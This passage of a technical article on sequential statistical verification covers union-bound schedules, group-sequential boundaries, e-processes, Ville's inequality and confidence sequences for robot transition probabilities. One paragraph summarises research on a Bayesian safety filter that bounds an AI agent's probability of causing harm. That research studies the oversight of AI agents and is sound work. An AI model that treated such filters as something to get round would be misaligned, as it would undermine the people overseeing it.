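| b·iᶜ (polynomial) | (a/c) · ln(n/b) | (n/b)^(1/c) · ln a |
| b·cⁱ (exponential) | a · ln(log_c(n/b)) | log_c(n/b) · ln a |

The combination in the top right entry fails because g grows as fast as n. All the others converge. The bottom left is the best, with checks at, say, doubling sample sizes and shares that fall as 1/i². There g grows only as ln ln n, and the width shrinks like √(ln ln n / n). No method that stays valid indefinitely can have a width that shrinks at a faster rate because, by the law of the iterated logarithm, the observed frequency differs from p by an amount of that order infinitely often.

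With doubling, however, a robot that narrowly fails one check needs many more trials before the next. Suppose the robot's engineer checks at 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 trials and so on, with squared spending and δ = 0.025 per step, and each step's observed success rate is 0.96 throughout. At the sixth check, after 32,000 trials per step, Hoeffding's margin is 0.0115 and the product of the lower limits is 0.8997, just short of 0.90. The next check is another 32,000 trials away, but the robot would have passed if the sixth check had come at about 33,000 trials.

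The engineer can't insert an extra check at that point, but could have planned a finer schedule at the start. If the sample size grows by 10% between checks instead of doubling, a thousandfold increase in data takes 73 checks instead of 10. With squared spending, this adds only about 4 to ln h(i). Checking after every sample is also valid with squared spending, but ln h(i) then grows as 2 ln n, and the robot would need about 110,000 trials per step to pass.

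Even with a good schedule, the union bound is looser than necessary because it doesn't account for the overlap between the data at successive checks. Methods that are valid after every sample, without a schedule, avoid much of this looseness.

### An early sound algorithm, and a bug in its code

Ashok and colleagues already divided δ among the checks in 2019. Their algorithm alternates between simulating the system and solving the learned model. The i-th solving phase is allotted δ/2ⁱ, which is split equally among the transitions. If the algorithm is given only a lower bound p_min on the non-zero probabilities, it allows for up to 1/p_min successors per action.

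They prove that a user can interrupt the algorithm at any time and get an interval that is correct with the required confidence, however many simulations each phase contains. The theorem does not limit the interval's width, which could be as large as 1. A second theorem shows that some sequence of phase lengths reaches any desired precision, but the sequence they construct needs too many simulations to be practical.

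Ashok and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations in every phase of their experiments. Phases of constant length combined with halved shares of δ never converge. If every simulation visits a given state–action pair once, the margin for its transitions stays above √(ln 2 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0059. If only one simulation in a hundred visits the pair, the margin stays above about 0.059. Making the phases progressively longer would remove this lower limit. The algorithm resets its bounds at the start of each solving phase. It could keep the tightest earlier bounds without using any more of δ, since the guarantee covers all phases together.

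When Kueffner and colleagues set out to compare their methods with this one, they found that the original code did not distribute the confidence correctly. They wrote a new version in which the phases double in length. The bug does not affect the theorems, but the precisions published in 2019 may be better than correct code would have achieved.

The phases count simulations, so the number of visits to each pair is random, and the three-line proof does not cover the algorithm as it stands. Researchers in reinforcement learning had already dealt with this problem.

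### Time inside the bound

Reinforcement learning algorithms are designed to collect as much reward as possible while still learning the system. Many of them build a confidence set of models, much as a verifier does, but then act as if the most favourable model in the set were true. They recompute the set repeatedly, so their designers had to make it valid every time.

One solution is to limit how often the intervals are recomputed. *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (Strehl and Littman, 2008) uses only the first m samples of each state–action pair. With S states and A actions, the intervals can then change at most S·A·m times. Splitting δ equally gives each version of the intervals a share proportional to δ/(SAm), so the bound contains ln(SAm/δ) where a single check would have ln(1/δ). The value of m depends on the precision and confidence the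 user asks for.

The algorithm UCRL2 has no such limit. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound on its total loss of reward that holds, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every running time at once. The confidence set makes this possible because its size depends on the elapsed time. *Reinforcement Learning in a Birth and Death Process* (2023) gives the condition for a state–action pair with N visits before time t:

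Σ over s′ of |p̂(s′) − p(s′)| ≤ √( 14 · S · ln(2At/δ) / max{1, N} ).

The t inside the logarithm serves as a spending function. For a fixed N, the sum on the left reaches ε with probability at most 2^S · exp(−Nε²/2), by a standard inequality. Substituting the right-hand side for ε gives 2^S · (δ/(2At))^(7S), which is at most δ/(64·S·A·t⁷). The visit count N is random but always less than t, so a union bound over its possible values and all S·A pairs limits the error probability at time t to δ/(64t⁶). Summed over all t, this is less than δ/60.

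Because the bound holds at every time and for every visit count, UCRL2 can use the data to decide when to recompute its confidence set. It does so when the visits to some state-action pair since the last recomputation equal all the earlier visits to that pair. No pair's count can more than double between recomputations, so the result resembles a doubling schedule, but it doesn't have to be fixed in advance. A verifier could use the same rule, although the bound's large constants make the intervals wide.

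Some later versions fix the length of the experiment. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives a confidence set for K episodes of H steps each, whose radius after n visits is 4√( S · ln(SAHK/δ) / max(n, 1) ). The planned total of HK steps replaces the elapsed time, and the guarantee ends with the last planned episode.

### When the number of checks has a limit

An engineer who knows that there will be at most K checks can give each one δ/K. With weekly checks for a year, the last check gets 1/52 of δ, or 1.9%, compared with 0.02% under squared spending. If the limit is on samples instead, a doubling schedule keeps K small, since going from 1,000 to 1,024,000 samples takes only 11 checks. The last planned check uses up δ, so the engineer cannot validly add another, even if the result was close. An engineer who may want to continue can reserve part of δ at the start, say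 a fifth, for an open-ended schedule afterwards.

The equal split still ignores the overlap between data sets. Group-sequential methods, which statisticians developed for clinical trials, take it into account. They work with the estimation error at each check, measured in standard errors, and calculate how far it is likely to stray at any of the K checks. Stuart Pocock's boundary from 1977 uses the same critical value throughout. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary from 1979 is very strict at first and relaxes as data accumulate. For ten equally spaced checks of normal data with δ = 0.05, the critical values in standard errors are:

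| Method | First check | Last check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full δ at every check (invalid) | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Equal split | 2.81 | 2.81 |
| Pocock | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 6.60 | 2.09 |

The O'Brien–Fleming boundary suits an engineer who expects to need most of the data and wants the early checks mainly to catch extreme results. Its final interval is only about 6% wider than the interval from a single check.

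According to *Confidence Horizons* (Mathis and Waudby-Smith, 2026), calculating such boundaries requires K numerical integrations, one after another, and small errors build up as K grows. A popular software package, gsDesign, allows at most 30 checks for the family that contains both boundaries. Gordon Lan and David DeMets proposed an alternative that spends δ on the probability that the *first* miss happens at each check. This avoids the union bound's double counting of overlapping misses. According to Mathis and Waudby-Smith, its approximations to the two classical boundaries are poor for small K, and the algorithms become numerically unstable for large K.

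Their own method removes the schedule but keeps the limit. The engineer chooses a first sample size m and a last one R·m, and may look after every sample in between. In the version that corresponds to Pocock's boundary, the interval after t samples is

p̂ ± c · σ̂ / √t,

where σ̂ is the estimated standard deviation of a single observation. The constant c depends only on δ and the ratio R. With R = 1 it is 1.96 for δ = 0.05, which gives the textbook interval for a single check. A larger R makes c larger, and beyond R·m samples there is no guarantee.

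To find c, Mathis and Waudby-Smith replace the running sum of the data with Brownian motion, the continuous random path that such sums resemble in large samples. They derive exact formulas for how far this path strays between the first and last sample sizes. The formulas cover the shapes that correspond to Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming and one of constant width, and they need at most one numerical integration. For other shapes, c comes from simulation and may be slightly too small.

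The coverage is only asymptotic, so it approaches 1 − δ as m grows but is not guaranteed at any particular m. In their simulations, the approximation became good at around m = 100 for a skewed distribution, and sooner for more symmetric ones. On normal data, checking after every sample with this method made experiments shorter on average than group-sequential tests did, but the group-sequential tests, with a few planned checks, were somewhat more likely to detect an effect.

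The guarantee is only asymptotic, which is a serious limitation for verification because reliable systems have success probabilities close to 1. Suppose p = 0.999 and m = 1,000. With probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, the first 1,000 trials contain no failures. Then σ̂ is zero, and the interval shrinks to the single point 1, which excludes the true value. The chance of a miss is therefore at least about 37%, even if the stated δ is 0.05. Group-sequential intervals that rely on the same normal approximation fail in the same way. Clopper–Pearson intervals that split δ equally among the checks are wider, but their guarantee holds at every sample size and for every p.

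## Testing candidate models with e-processes

E-processes need no schedule of checks and make better use of the overlap between successive data sets. An e-process tests a proposed value for a transition probability by tracking the winnings of an imaginary gambler who bets against that value on each trial, at odds that are fair if the value is right. A large gain is unlikely in a fair game, so it is evidence that the value is wrong.

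### The game

Let q be a candidate for the success probability of one of the robot's steps. The gambler starts with wealth 1 and, before each trial, names a prediction u for the probability of success. A success multiplies the gambler's wealth by u/q, and a failure multiplies it by (1 − u)/(1 − q). If q is the true probability, the expected factor is

q · u/q + (1 − q) · (1 − u)/(1 − q) = u + (1 − u) = 1,

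whatever u is. Predicting u = q amounts to not betting, because both factors are then 1.

After n trials, the wealth is a likelihood ratio, the probability that the gambler's predictions assigned to the observed outcomes divided by the probability that q assigns to them.

If the true probability p differs from q, the gambler can profit. Each trial multiplies the wealth, so it adds to the logarithm of the wealth, and the law of large numbers applies to that sum. The best prediction on average is p itself, which adds

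p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

per trial. For p = 0.96 and q = 0.94 this is about 0.0040, so a gambler who always predicts 0.96 needs roughly 750 trials to turn 1 into 20. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, recommend judging bets by this growth rate, partly because maximising it never leads a gambler to risk everything on one trial.

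### Martingales, e-processes and Ville's inequality

A martingale is a running quantity whose expected next value, given all the data so far, equals its present value. For a supermartingale, the expected next value is at most the present value. If q is true, the gambler's wealth is a martingale, and because it starts at 1 and never becomes negative, it is a test martingale.

Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, define an e-process as a non-negative process whose expected value is at most 1 at every stopping time, under every model that the hypothesis allows. Its value at a stopping time is an e-value. E-processes include all test martingales and, more generally, all non-negative supermartingales that start at 1.

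Jean Ville published the central result in 1939. If M is an e-process and the hypothesis is true, then

Pr(Mₙ ≥ 1/δ for some n) ≤ δ.

To prove it, let the gambler stop as soon as the wealth reaches 1/δ, or after trial n if that comes first. This is a stopping time, so the expected final wealth is at most 1. Let Aₙ be the event that the wealth reached 1/δ by trial n. The final wealth is at least 1/δ if Aₙ happens and at least 0 otherwise, so

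1 ≥ E[final wealth] ≥ (1/δ) · Pr(Aₙ),

and therefore Pr(Aₙ) ≤ δ. This holds for every n. Since Aₙ can only become more likely as n grows, the probability of ever reaching 1/δ is the limit of these probabilities, which is also at most δ.

For δ = 0.05, the threshold 1/δ is 20. The bound in the proof is loose only when the wealth jumps past 1/δ instead of landing on it, or when it never reaches 1/δ but doesn't fall to zero.

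The schedules in the previous section are also bets, but crude ones. At each check i, the engineer in effect pays 1/h(i) for a lottery ticket that pays 1/δ if the interval excludes q, and nothing otherwise. If q is true, the ticket's expected payoff is at most its price, and all the tickets together cost at most 1. If the interval only just contains q, the ticket pays nothing, so the engineer carries none of that evidence against q forward to the next check, whereas trial-by-trial bets do.

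Checking the results after every trial can reduce the number of trials needed. Abraham Wald's sequential test from the 1940s tracks the likelihood ratio between two fixed parameter values. To tell a fair coin from one with p = 0.6, with an error probability of 0.05 in each direction, the best test with a fixed number of tosses needs 280. In simulations by Ramdas and Wang, a version of Wald's test that stops when the ratio reaches 20 or 1/20 took about 138 tosses on average for the fair coin and 139 for the biased one. The saving was smaller for a coin with p = 0.55, which took about 235 tosses on average.

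### Five trials by hand

A gambler who doesn't know p has to learn it while betting. Kueffner and colleagues first write down the frequency of successes so far as the prediction, but using it unmodified can bankrupt the gambler. After an initial success the frequency is 1, so the gambler stakes everything on further successes and loses it all at the first failure. An initial failure likewise leads to ruin at the first success. The test remains valid, but only because a gambler with no money can never reject anything. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and advise smoothing the estimate.

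A simple way to smooth it is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so that u = (successes + 1)/(trials + 2). Suppose the outcomes are success, success, failure, success, success:

| Trial | Outcome | Predicted chance of success | Factor if q = 0.5 | Wealth | Factor if q = 0.2 | Wealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | success | 1/2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
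| 2 | success | 2/3 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 3.33 | 8.33 |
| 3 | failure | 3/4 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 2.60 |
| 4 | success | 3/5 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 3.00 | 7.81 |
| 5 | success | 2/3 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 3.33 | 26.04 |

The wealth against q = 0.2 has passed 20, so the gambler can reject that value at δ = 0.05. The gambler has practically no evidence against q = 0.5. Both games use the same predictions and differ only in their odds, so the gambler can play against every q at once. The values not yet rejected form a confidence sequence.

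The gambler must fix each prediction before seeing the outcome, because the expected factor is 1 only while the outcome is still random. A gambler who saw the outcomes first could predict 1 for every success and 0 for every failure. Against q = 0.5, these predictions would double the wealth on each toss of a fair coin and multiply it by 32 after five tosses.

A less obvious way to cheat is to compute the frequency from all five trials and then use it as the prediction for each of them. The resulting wealth is never below 1, and its expected value after five trials is 3.51 even if q is true. Classical likelihood-ratio tests also use the best-fitting value from the full data, but they need a higher threshold to compensate.

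### The Beta mixture in closed form

The gambler can also avoid predicting by dividing the initial capital among all possible values of u and leaving each part to bet on its own value forever. After k successes in n trials, the part assigned to u has grown by the factor

uᵏ(1 − u)ⁿ⁻ᵏ / ( qᵏ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ ).

Each part is a test martingale if q is true. A weighted average of test martingales is also a test martingale if the gambler fixes the weights in advance, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values.

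A convenient choice of weights is the Beta density with parameters a and b,

π(u) = uᵃ⁻¹(1 − u)ᵇ⁻¹ / B(a, b),

where B(a, b) is the constant that makes the density integrate to 1. Multiplying π(u) by uᵏ(1 − u)ⁿ⁻ᵏ only changes the exponents, so the integral is another value of B and the total wealth is

Mₙ(q) = B(a + k, b + n − k) / ( B(a, b) · qᵏ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ ).

This equals the wealth of a gambler who predicts (a + k)/(a + b + n) before each new trial, because B(a + 1, b)/B(a, b) = a/(a + b). With a = b = 1 the weights are uniform, the predictions are those in the table, and the formula becomes

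Mₙ(q) = 1 / ( (n + 1) · Pr(k successes in n trials, if q is true) ).

For q = 0.2 and four successes in five trials, the binomial probability is 0.0064, so the gambler's wealth is 1/(6 × 0.0064) = 26.04, as in the table. The gambler rejects q when the binomial probability of the observed count is at most δ/(n + 1). Having to learn p reduces the gambler's wealth by at most a factor of n + 1 compared with the best fixed prediction in hindsight.

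The game also works for actions with more than two successors. Kueffner and colleagues let the gambler predict a whole distribution u over next states, and arriving in state r multiplies the wealth by u(r)/q(r). The expected factor is again 1, so one test covers the whole distribution and the engineer doesn't have to divide δ among its transitions.

### Prior divided by posterior

A Bayesian would call π a prior density for the unknown probability. After k successes in n trials, the posterior density at q is

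πₙ(q) = π(q) · qᵏ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ / ∫ π(u) · uᵏ(1 − u)ⁿ⁻ᵏ du.

Dividing the prior density by the posterior density cancels π(q) and leaves

π(q) / πₙ(q) = ∫ π(u) · uᵏ(1 − u)ⁿ⁻ᵏ du / ( qᵏ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ ) = Mₙ(q).

Anyone who has computed a posterior can therefore find the gambler's wealth by dividing the prior density at q by the posterior density at q. In the five-trial example, the prior density at 0.2 is 1 and the posterior, Beta(5, 2), has density 0.0384 there, so the wealth is 1/0.0384 = 26.04, as before. The test rejects q once its posterior density has fallen to δ times its prior density.

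Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, prove that this ratio is a martingale at the true parameter for any prior that gives weight to every possible value. The true probability can be a fixed number in a region where the prior puts very little weight, and the chance of ever rejecting it is still at most δ. A poor prior only slows the growth of the evidence against false values. When Waudby-Smith and Ramdas tried different priors for the number of green balls in an urn of 1,000, a prior peaked at the truth gave the narrowest confidence sequences, and a badly wrong one gave wider ones that still behaved well. The engineer must choose the prior before seeing the data, for the same reason that the gambler must predict before each outcome.

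*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same ratio to bound the probability that an AI agent's action causes harm when the true model of the world is unknown. It assumes a countable list of theories, one of which is true and has prior probability w > 0. One divided by the posterior probability of the true theory is a supermartingale that starts at 1/w. By Ville's inequality, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ · w, with probability at least 1 − δ. A safety filter that keeps every theory whose posterior is at least a cutoff α < δ · w therefore keeps the true theory at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. Whenever it does, the highest harm probability among the theories it keeps is an upper bound on the true harm probability.

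This is robust verification with a set of theories in place of an interval MDP, and the bound can be very conservative. Bengio and colleagues tested it on a small decision problem with 1,024 equally likely theories, where a guarantee at δ = 0.05 requires α below about 0.00005. With α close to 0, the filter rejected almost every action, so the agent caused little harm but earned little reward. The guarantee also assumes exact posteriors, and Bengio and colleagues list computing them efficiently for realistic models as an open problem.

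### Testing a requirement directly

An engineer usually wants to refute a range of values, such as "this step succeeds with probability at most 0.94". Suppose the gambler uses the odds for q = 0.94 and only ever makes predictions u above 0.94. If the true probability is p, the expected factor is

p · u/0.94 + (1 − p) · (1 − u)/0.06.

This increases with p and equals 1 at p = 0.94, so it is at most 1 for every p in the range. The wealth is therefore a supermartingale for every p in the hypothesis, so a single game is enough to test the whole hypothesis.

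The restriction on u is necessary. If p and u are both 0.5, the hypothesis is true but the expected factor is 4.4, because the gambler is paid for each failure at the odds for 0.94, and failures are far more common than those odds imply.

The choice of bet makes a large difference to the result. If the robot succeeds in 960 of 1,000 trials, the final wealth is:

| How the gambler bets | Wealth after 1,000 trials |
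| --- | --- |
| Everything on 0.96 | 54 |
| Evenly over all values from 0.94 to 1 | 14 |
| Everything on 0.99 | less than one billionth |

The first gambler can reject the hypothesis at δ = 0.05 but was lucky to guess the right value. The third guessed slightly too high and lost nearly everything, because each failure took five-sixths of the gambler's wealth. The second did not guess a value, and if the success rate stays at 0.96, this gambler's wealth will pass 20 after about 1,100 trials. A single check planned for 1,000 trials would already have rejected the hypothesis, because the chance of 960 or more successes at p = 0.94 is about 0.003. The second gambler needs more data than the single check but can stop at any time.

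Another method works for any predictions. The gambler plays a separate game against every q up to 0.94 and reports the lowest wealth. Whichever of these q is true, the reported wealth never exceeds the wealth in the game against that q, so it is an e-process. This is the same as dividing by the largest likelihood that the hypothesis allows, which *Universal Inference* (Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan, 2020) does for hypotheses of almost any form.

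The reported wealth is not always a supermartingale. With uniform weights, it is 0.5 after one failure. If p = 0.94, its expected value after the next trial rises to 0.65, even though the hypothesis is true. Ville's inequality still applies because its proof needs only the limit on the expected value at stopping times. On the robot's 1,000 trials, the final wealth is only 0.84 because the gambler spread most of the capital over values far below 0.94.

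### Adding another batch

Suppose an engineer stops with a wealth of 5 against the hypothesis "at most 0.94". A colleague finds this promising and decides to run another batch, starting again from 1 and betting by a different method. If the second batch ends at 6, the combined wealth is 5 × 6 = 30, and they can reject the hypothesis at δ = 0.05.

Multiplying the two factors is valid because, if the hypothesis is true, the second factor has an expected value of at most 1 whatever happened in the first batch. The product's expected value is therefore no higher than the first factor's. The decision to continue, the size of the new batch and the betting method can all depend on the earlier results.

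For a single candidate q, the colleague can also use the first posterior as the new prior. The product is then

(prior / first posterior) × (first posterior / second posterior) = prior / second posterior,

which is the wealth from one uninterrupted run.

Losing batches have to count too. If the second batch had ended at 0.5, the combined wealth would have been 2.5. If an engineer discards losing batches and starts again at 1, each restart brings a new chance of up to δ of reaching 20, and the total error probability has no useful limit.

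### Combining evidence from different state–action pairs

A candidate model of the whole task gives one value, q₁, to picking up and another, q₂, to placing. The gambler can bet on both kinds of trial with the same money, and the wealth against the model is then the product M₁(q₁) · M₂(q₂). A large product refutes the claim that both values are right, but it doesn't show which value is wrong, or whether both are.

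The product is valid if every bet is fair given everything observed so far, including the results at other pairs. An MDP meets this condition because the next state depends only on the current state and action. The condition fails if the model leaves out something relevant. For example, if placing is harder after an awkward grip and the states don't record the grip, the results of earlier steps help predict the next one, and a gambler could profit even if q₁ and q₂ are the correct overall rates.

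The sampler may use the results so far to choose which pair to try next. Abandoning an action after a streak of failures caused a problem for schedules based on simulated runs, but it causes none here, because the wealth for that action stays the same until the next visit.

Multiplying the wealth from each step can test a requirement on the whole task. To refute "the task succeeds with probability at most 0.90", the gambler needs a wealth of 20 against every pair of values with q₁ · q₂ ≤ 0.90. If each step succeeds in 960 of 1,000 trials, the hardest pair to refute is q₁ = q₂ ≈ 0.949. A gambler who always predicted 0.96 would have a wealth of 17 against that pair, just short of the required 20. With uniform weights and the same success rate, the gambler would need about 4,500 trials per step to reach 20.

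A weighted average of e-values is itself an e-value, however strongly they depend on one another, as long as the engineer chooses the weights without looking at the data. The engineer can therefore average e-values from two analyses of the same test runs, or from two robot arms that work at the same time and share a power supply. Ramdas and Wang show that, if nothing is known about the dependence, no valid rule for combining e-values can do better than a weighted average, in which part of the weight may go to the constant 1.

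Under continuous monitoring, if the decision to stop uses the records from both arms, each bet must also be fair given both records. Otherwise the engineer could stop one game using information that its odds didn't take into account. This condition applies to averages as well as products.

Averages and products can give opposite results. If ten pairs each have an e-value of 3, the product is 59,049 and the average is 3. If one pair has an e-value of 400 and the other nine have 0.1, the product is less than one millionth and the average is about 40. Products are better when many pairs each provide some evidence, and averages are better when one pair provides nearly all of it.

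### A running record

A confidence interval shows which values are compatible with the data at one δ. An e-process measures how strong the evidence is against a particular claim, and the engineer can update it after every trial. Readers can also apply different standards to the same record, rejecting the claim when the e-process reaches 20 for δ = 0.05 or 100 for δ = 0.01.

Ramdas and Wang illustrate the difference with a story about p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if the hypothesis is true. Bob plans 10,000 observations, looks at the data once after 5,000, carries on to the end and gets a p-value of 0.04. His boss, Alice, asks whether he would have stopped if the first 5,000 had been extremely one-sided, and he says yes. This means his sample size was never fixed, so the p-value is wrong even though he collected all 10,000 observations.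 If Bob had reported an e-process, his answer wouldn't have mattered, because its guarantee covers the stopping rule he was actually following.

Once the wealth has reached 1/δ, the engineer can reject the hypothesis at level δ even if the wealth later falls, because Ville's inequality covers the highest value the wealth ever reaches. One divided by that maximum is a p-value that remains valid under optional stopping. However, it can overstate the current evidence, and Ramdas and Wang compare it to judging a company by the most money it ever had. An engineer whose wealth peaked at 25 and has since dropped to 3 should report both numbers.

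## Building confidence sequences for transition probabilities

If the gambler bets against every candidate value q at once, the values not yet rejected form a confidence sequence. Some other methods give a short formula, some work better for probabilities near 0 or 1, and some treat all the successors of an action together.

Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins introduced confidence sequences in 1967, in a short paper on means, variances and medians. Later authors called them repeated, always-valid or anytime confidence intervals. The definition is still that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every interval in the sequence contains p.

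### Every sample size and every stopping time

As explained earlier, this is equivalent to coverage of at least 1 − δ at every stopping time. The argument relied on the rule "stop at the first miss". On most runs no miss ever comes, so the rule may never stop, and Kueffner and colleagues complete the proof by adding a deadline. Let T be the trial of the first miss, and let Tₙ be T or n, whichever is smaller. If T ≤ n, the interval at Tₙ misses p, so

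Pr(T ≤ n) ≤ Pr(the interval at Tₙ misses p) ≤ δ.

This holds for every n. Letting n grow gives Pr(a miss ever happens) ≤ δ, as the definition requires.

Steven Howard and three colleagues show in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* that the guarantee also covers times chosen with hindsight. An engineer can search the log after 5,000 trials and quote the interval from trial 700 because it looks best. If all the intervals contain p, so does the one the engineer picks.

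### Straight lines and stitching

Hoeffding's interval rests on an inequality for a single trial. If x is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then for any λ the expected value of exp(λ(x − p) − λ²/8) is at most 1. Multiplying these factors over the trials gives a supermartingale that starts at 1. By Ville's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, every n satisfies

p̂ − p < ln(1/δ)/(λn) + λ/8.

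At n = 8·ln(1/δ)/λ², the right-hand side equals √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), the one-sided Hoeffding margin for a single planned check, so validity at all other sample sizes does not widen the margin there. However, the margin never falls below λ/8, half its value at that n, so a single λ cannot give an interval that shrinks to zero.

Stitching uses a different λ for each range of sample sizes:

1. Divide the trials into epochs that double in length.
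2. Give each epoch a share of δ, using a spending function.
3. Choose the λ that gives the smallest margin near the middle of the epoch.
4. Add up the shares, so that all the bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.

Unlike a schedule of checks, this covers every trial inside an epoch. The price is small, since at the two ends of a doubling epoch the margin is only 1.5% wider than the best λ for that sample size would give. With shares that fall as 1/k^1.4, Howard and colleagues obtain a formula that becomes, for successes and failures,

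p̂ ± 0.85 · √( (ln ln(2n) + 0.72 · ln(10.4/δ)) / n ).

The general version of the stitched interval has 1.7 in place of 0.85, because it allows for data that vary twice as much. Kueffner and colleagues use 1.7 in their appendix, so their interval is valid but twice as wide as it needs to be.

The width shrinks at the best possible rate, √(ln ln n / n), but Howard and colleagues don't recommend stitching unless a simple formula is essential. They prefer to average the supermartingale over all λ with normal weights, which gives

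p̂ ± (1/n) · √( (n/4 + ρ) · ln( (n/4 + ρ) / (δ²ρ) ) ).

This normal mixture eventually shrinks slightly more slowly than the stitched interval, at a rate of √(ln n / n), but in their comparison it was narrower over about three orders of magnitude of sample size. The engineer chooses ρ in advance to suit the expected amount of data. For δ = 0.05, a good value is about the expected number of trials divided by 33. A poor guess does little harm. With a hundred times as much data as planned, the margin is 3.6 standard errors instead of 3.0.

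### Using the observed variance

All these margins are wide enough to cover p = ½, where a single outcome has standard deviation 0.5. At p = 0.96 the standard deviation is only 0.196, so in large samples the interval is about two and a half times as wide as it needs to be.

Putting the observed variance directly into the formula breaks the guarantee. When Howard and colleagues simulated this for the normal mixture with p = 0.01, the intervals missed the true value more often than δ allows. When successes are rare, a long run of failures makes the observed variance nearly zero, and the interval narrows around the wrong value.

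An empirical-Bernstein confidence sequence corrects for this. It measures variation by how far each outcome falls from a prediction based on earlier outcomes:

V = Σ (xᵢ − p̂ᵢ₋₁)², or 1 if the sum is smaller,

where p̂ᵢ₋₁ is the frequency before trial i. For δ = 0.05, the version by Howard and colleagues is

p̂ ± ( 1.7 · √( V · (ln ln(2V) + 3.8) ) + 3.4 · ln ln(2V) + 13 ) / n.

After n identical outcomes the margin is still about 15/n, so the interval does not collapse to a single point. The extra terms make the interval wide in small samples. With a success rate of 0.96, it becomes narrower than the stitched interval after roughly 150 trials and is about a third narrower by 1,000 trials.

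Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, give another version, in which λ changes from trial to trial:

Σλᵢxᵢ / Σλᵢ ± ( ln(2/δ) + Σ (xᵢ − μ̂ᵢ₋₁)² · (−ln(1 − λᵢ) − λᵢ) ) / Σλᵢ.

The recommended λₜ is √( 2 · ln(2/δ) / (σ̂²ₜ₋₁ · t · ln(1 + t)) ), capped at ½ or ¾. The estimates μ̂ and σ̂² start at ½ and ¼ and use only earlier outcomes. Later trials get smaller weights, so the interval is centred on a weighted average of the outcomes, which can differ from p̂. The formula needs only a few running sums, and Waudby-Smith and Ramdas found it more than 500 times faster to compute than an empirical-Bernstein mixture of similar width.

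### Betting intervals

The exponential factors above have an expected value of at most 1, and usually below 1, so the gambler loses a little on average even when the candidate value is right. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas remove this loss by using the wealth from a fair bet directly:

K(q) = Π (1 + λᵢ · (xᵢ − q)), with each λᵢ between −1/(1 − q) and 1/q.

If q is the true mean, each factor has an expected value of 1. For successes and failures, this is the game from the previous section with the prediction u = q + λq(1 − q). The formula also works for any measurements between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of its battery that a robot uses on each trip. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas prove that every test martingale for the mean of such data has this form, so an engineer who makes no further assumptions can improve the method only by choosing better bets.

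In their hedged version, the engineer bets half of the starting capital on the mean being above q and the other half on it being below. The engineer rejects q as soon as either half reaches 1/δ. The stakes follow the formula for λₜ above, with upper limits of c/q for the first half and c/(1 − q) for the second, where c is ½ or ¾. Apart from these limits, the stakes are the same for every q. This ensures that the values of q not rejected form an interval, whereas stakes chosen separately for each q can leave gaps.

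The limits of the interval have no formula. A program can either keep a running wealth for each point on a grid of candidate values or search for the two limits, recomputing the product over the whole history for every q it tries. The extra computation helps most when the data vary little and lie mostly to one side. For a fair coin, the hedged intervals are about as wide as the others.

### Keeping every value not yet rejected

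Each construction so far amounts to testing every candidate value and keeping those not yet rejected. According to Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, this approach can in principle match or improve on any other confidence sequence.

For successes and failures, the likelihood-ratio game makes the calculation easy. After k successes in n trials, the engineer keeps q if

−k · ln q − (n − k) · ln(1 − q) ≤ ln(1/δ) − Σ ln(probability that the gambler gave to outcome i).

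The left-hand side depends on the data only through k and n. The right-hand side doesn't depend on q, and a program can update it with one subtraction per trial. Kueffner and colleagues show that the left-hand side is convex in q with its minimum at p̂, so the surviving values form an interval around p̂. A program can find each limit by bisection, which repeatedly halves the range where the limit must lie. Thirty halvings locate the limit to about nine decimal places. If the program reports the outer end of the remaining range, rounding can only widen the interval.

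With the Beta mixture, uniform weights and δ = 0.025, a record of 960 successes in 1,000 trials gives the interval [0.9305, 0.9799]. The interval extends 0.030 below the observed frequency of 0.96 and 0.020 above it. This asymmetry is appropriate because, near 1, outcomes are more variable under a lower candidate probability.

### A whole next-state distribution at once

For an action with several successors, the usual approach builds a separate interval for each probability and divides δ among the intervals. The resulting box includes corners where many probabilities are at their worst limits together, which is far less plausible than any one of them being at its limit.

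The multinomial version of the game, in which the gambler predicts a whole distribution over the successors, avoids both problems. The confidence set is

C = { Q : M(Q) ≤ 1/δ },

where M(Q) is the wealth against a candidate distribution Q. The set excludes the true distribution P only if M(P) exceeds 1/δ, so one share of δ covers all the transitions, however many successors there are.

The gambler now has more to learn, and this makes the set larger. Suppose there are m successors and the gambler predicts (Nᵣ + 1)/(n + m) for state r after Nᵣ arrivals there in n visits. Then

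M(Q) = 1 / ( B · Pr(the observed counts, if Q is true) ),

where B is the number of ways to divide n visits among m successors. For two successors B is n + 1, as in the Beta mixture. For three successors and 100 visits, it is 5,151.

### The value test

Value iteration doesn't need the whole set C. At each state–action pair it needs only the lowest expected value of the next state,

minimum of Σ Q(r) · V(r) over all Q in C,

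where V(r) is the current value of successor r. Kueffner and colleagues reduce this to a search over a single number and call the method the value test.

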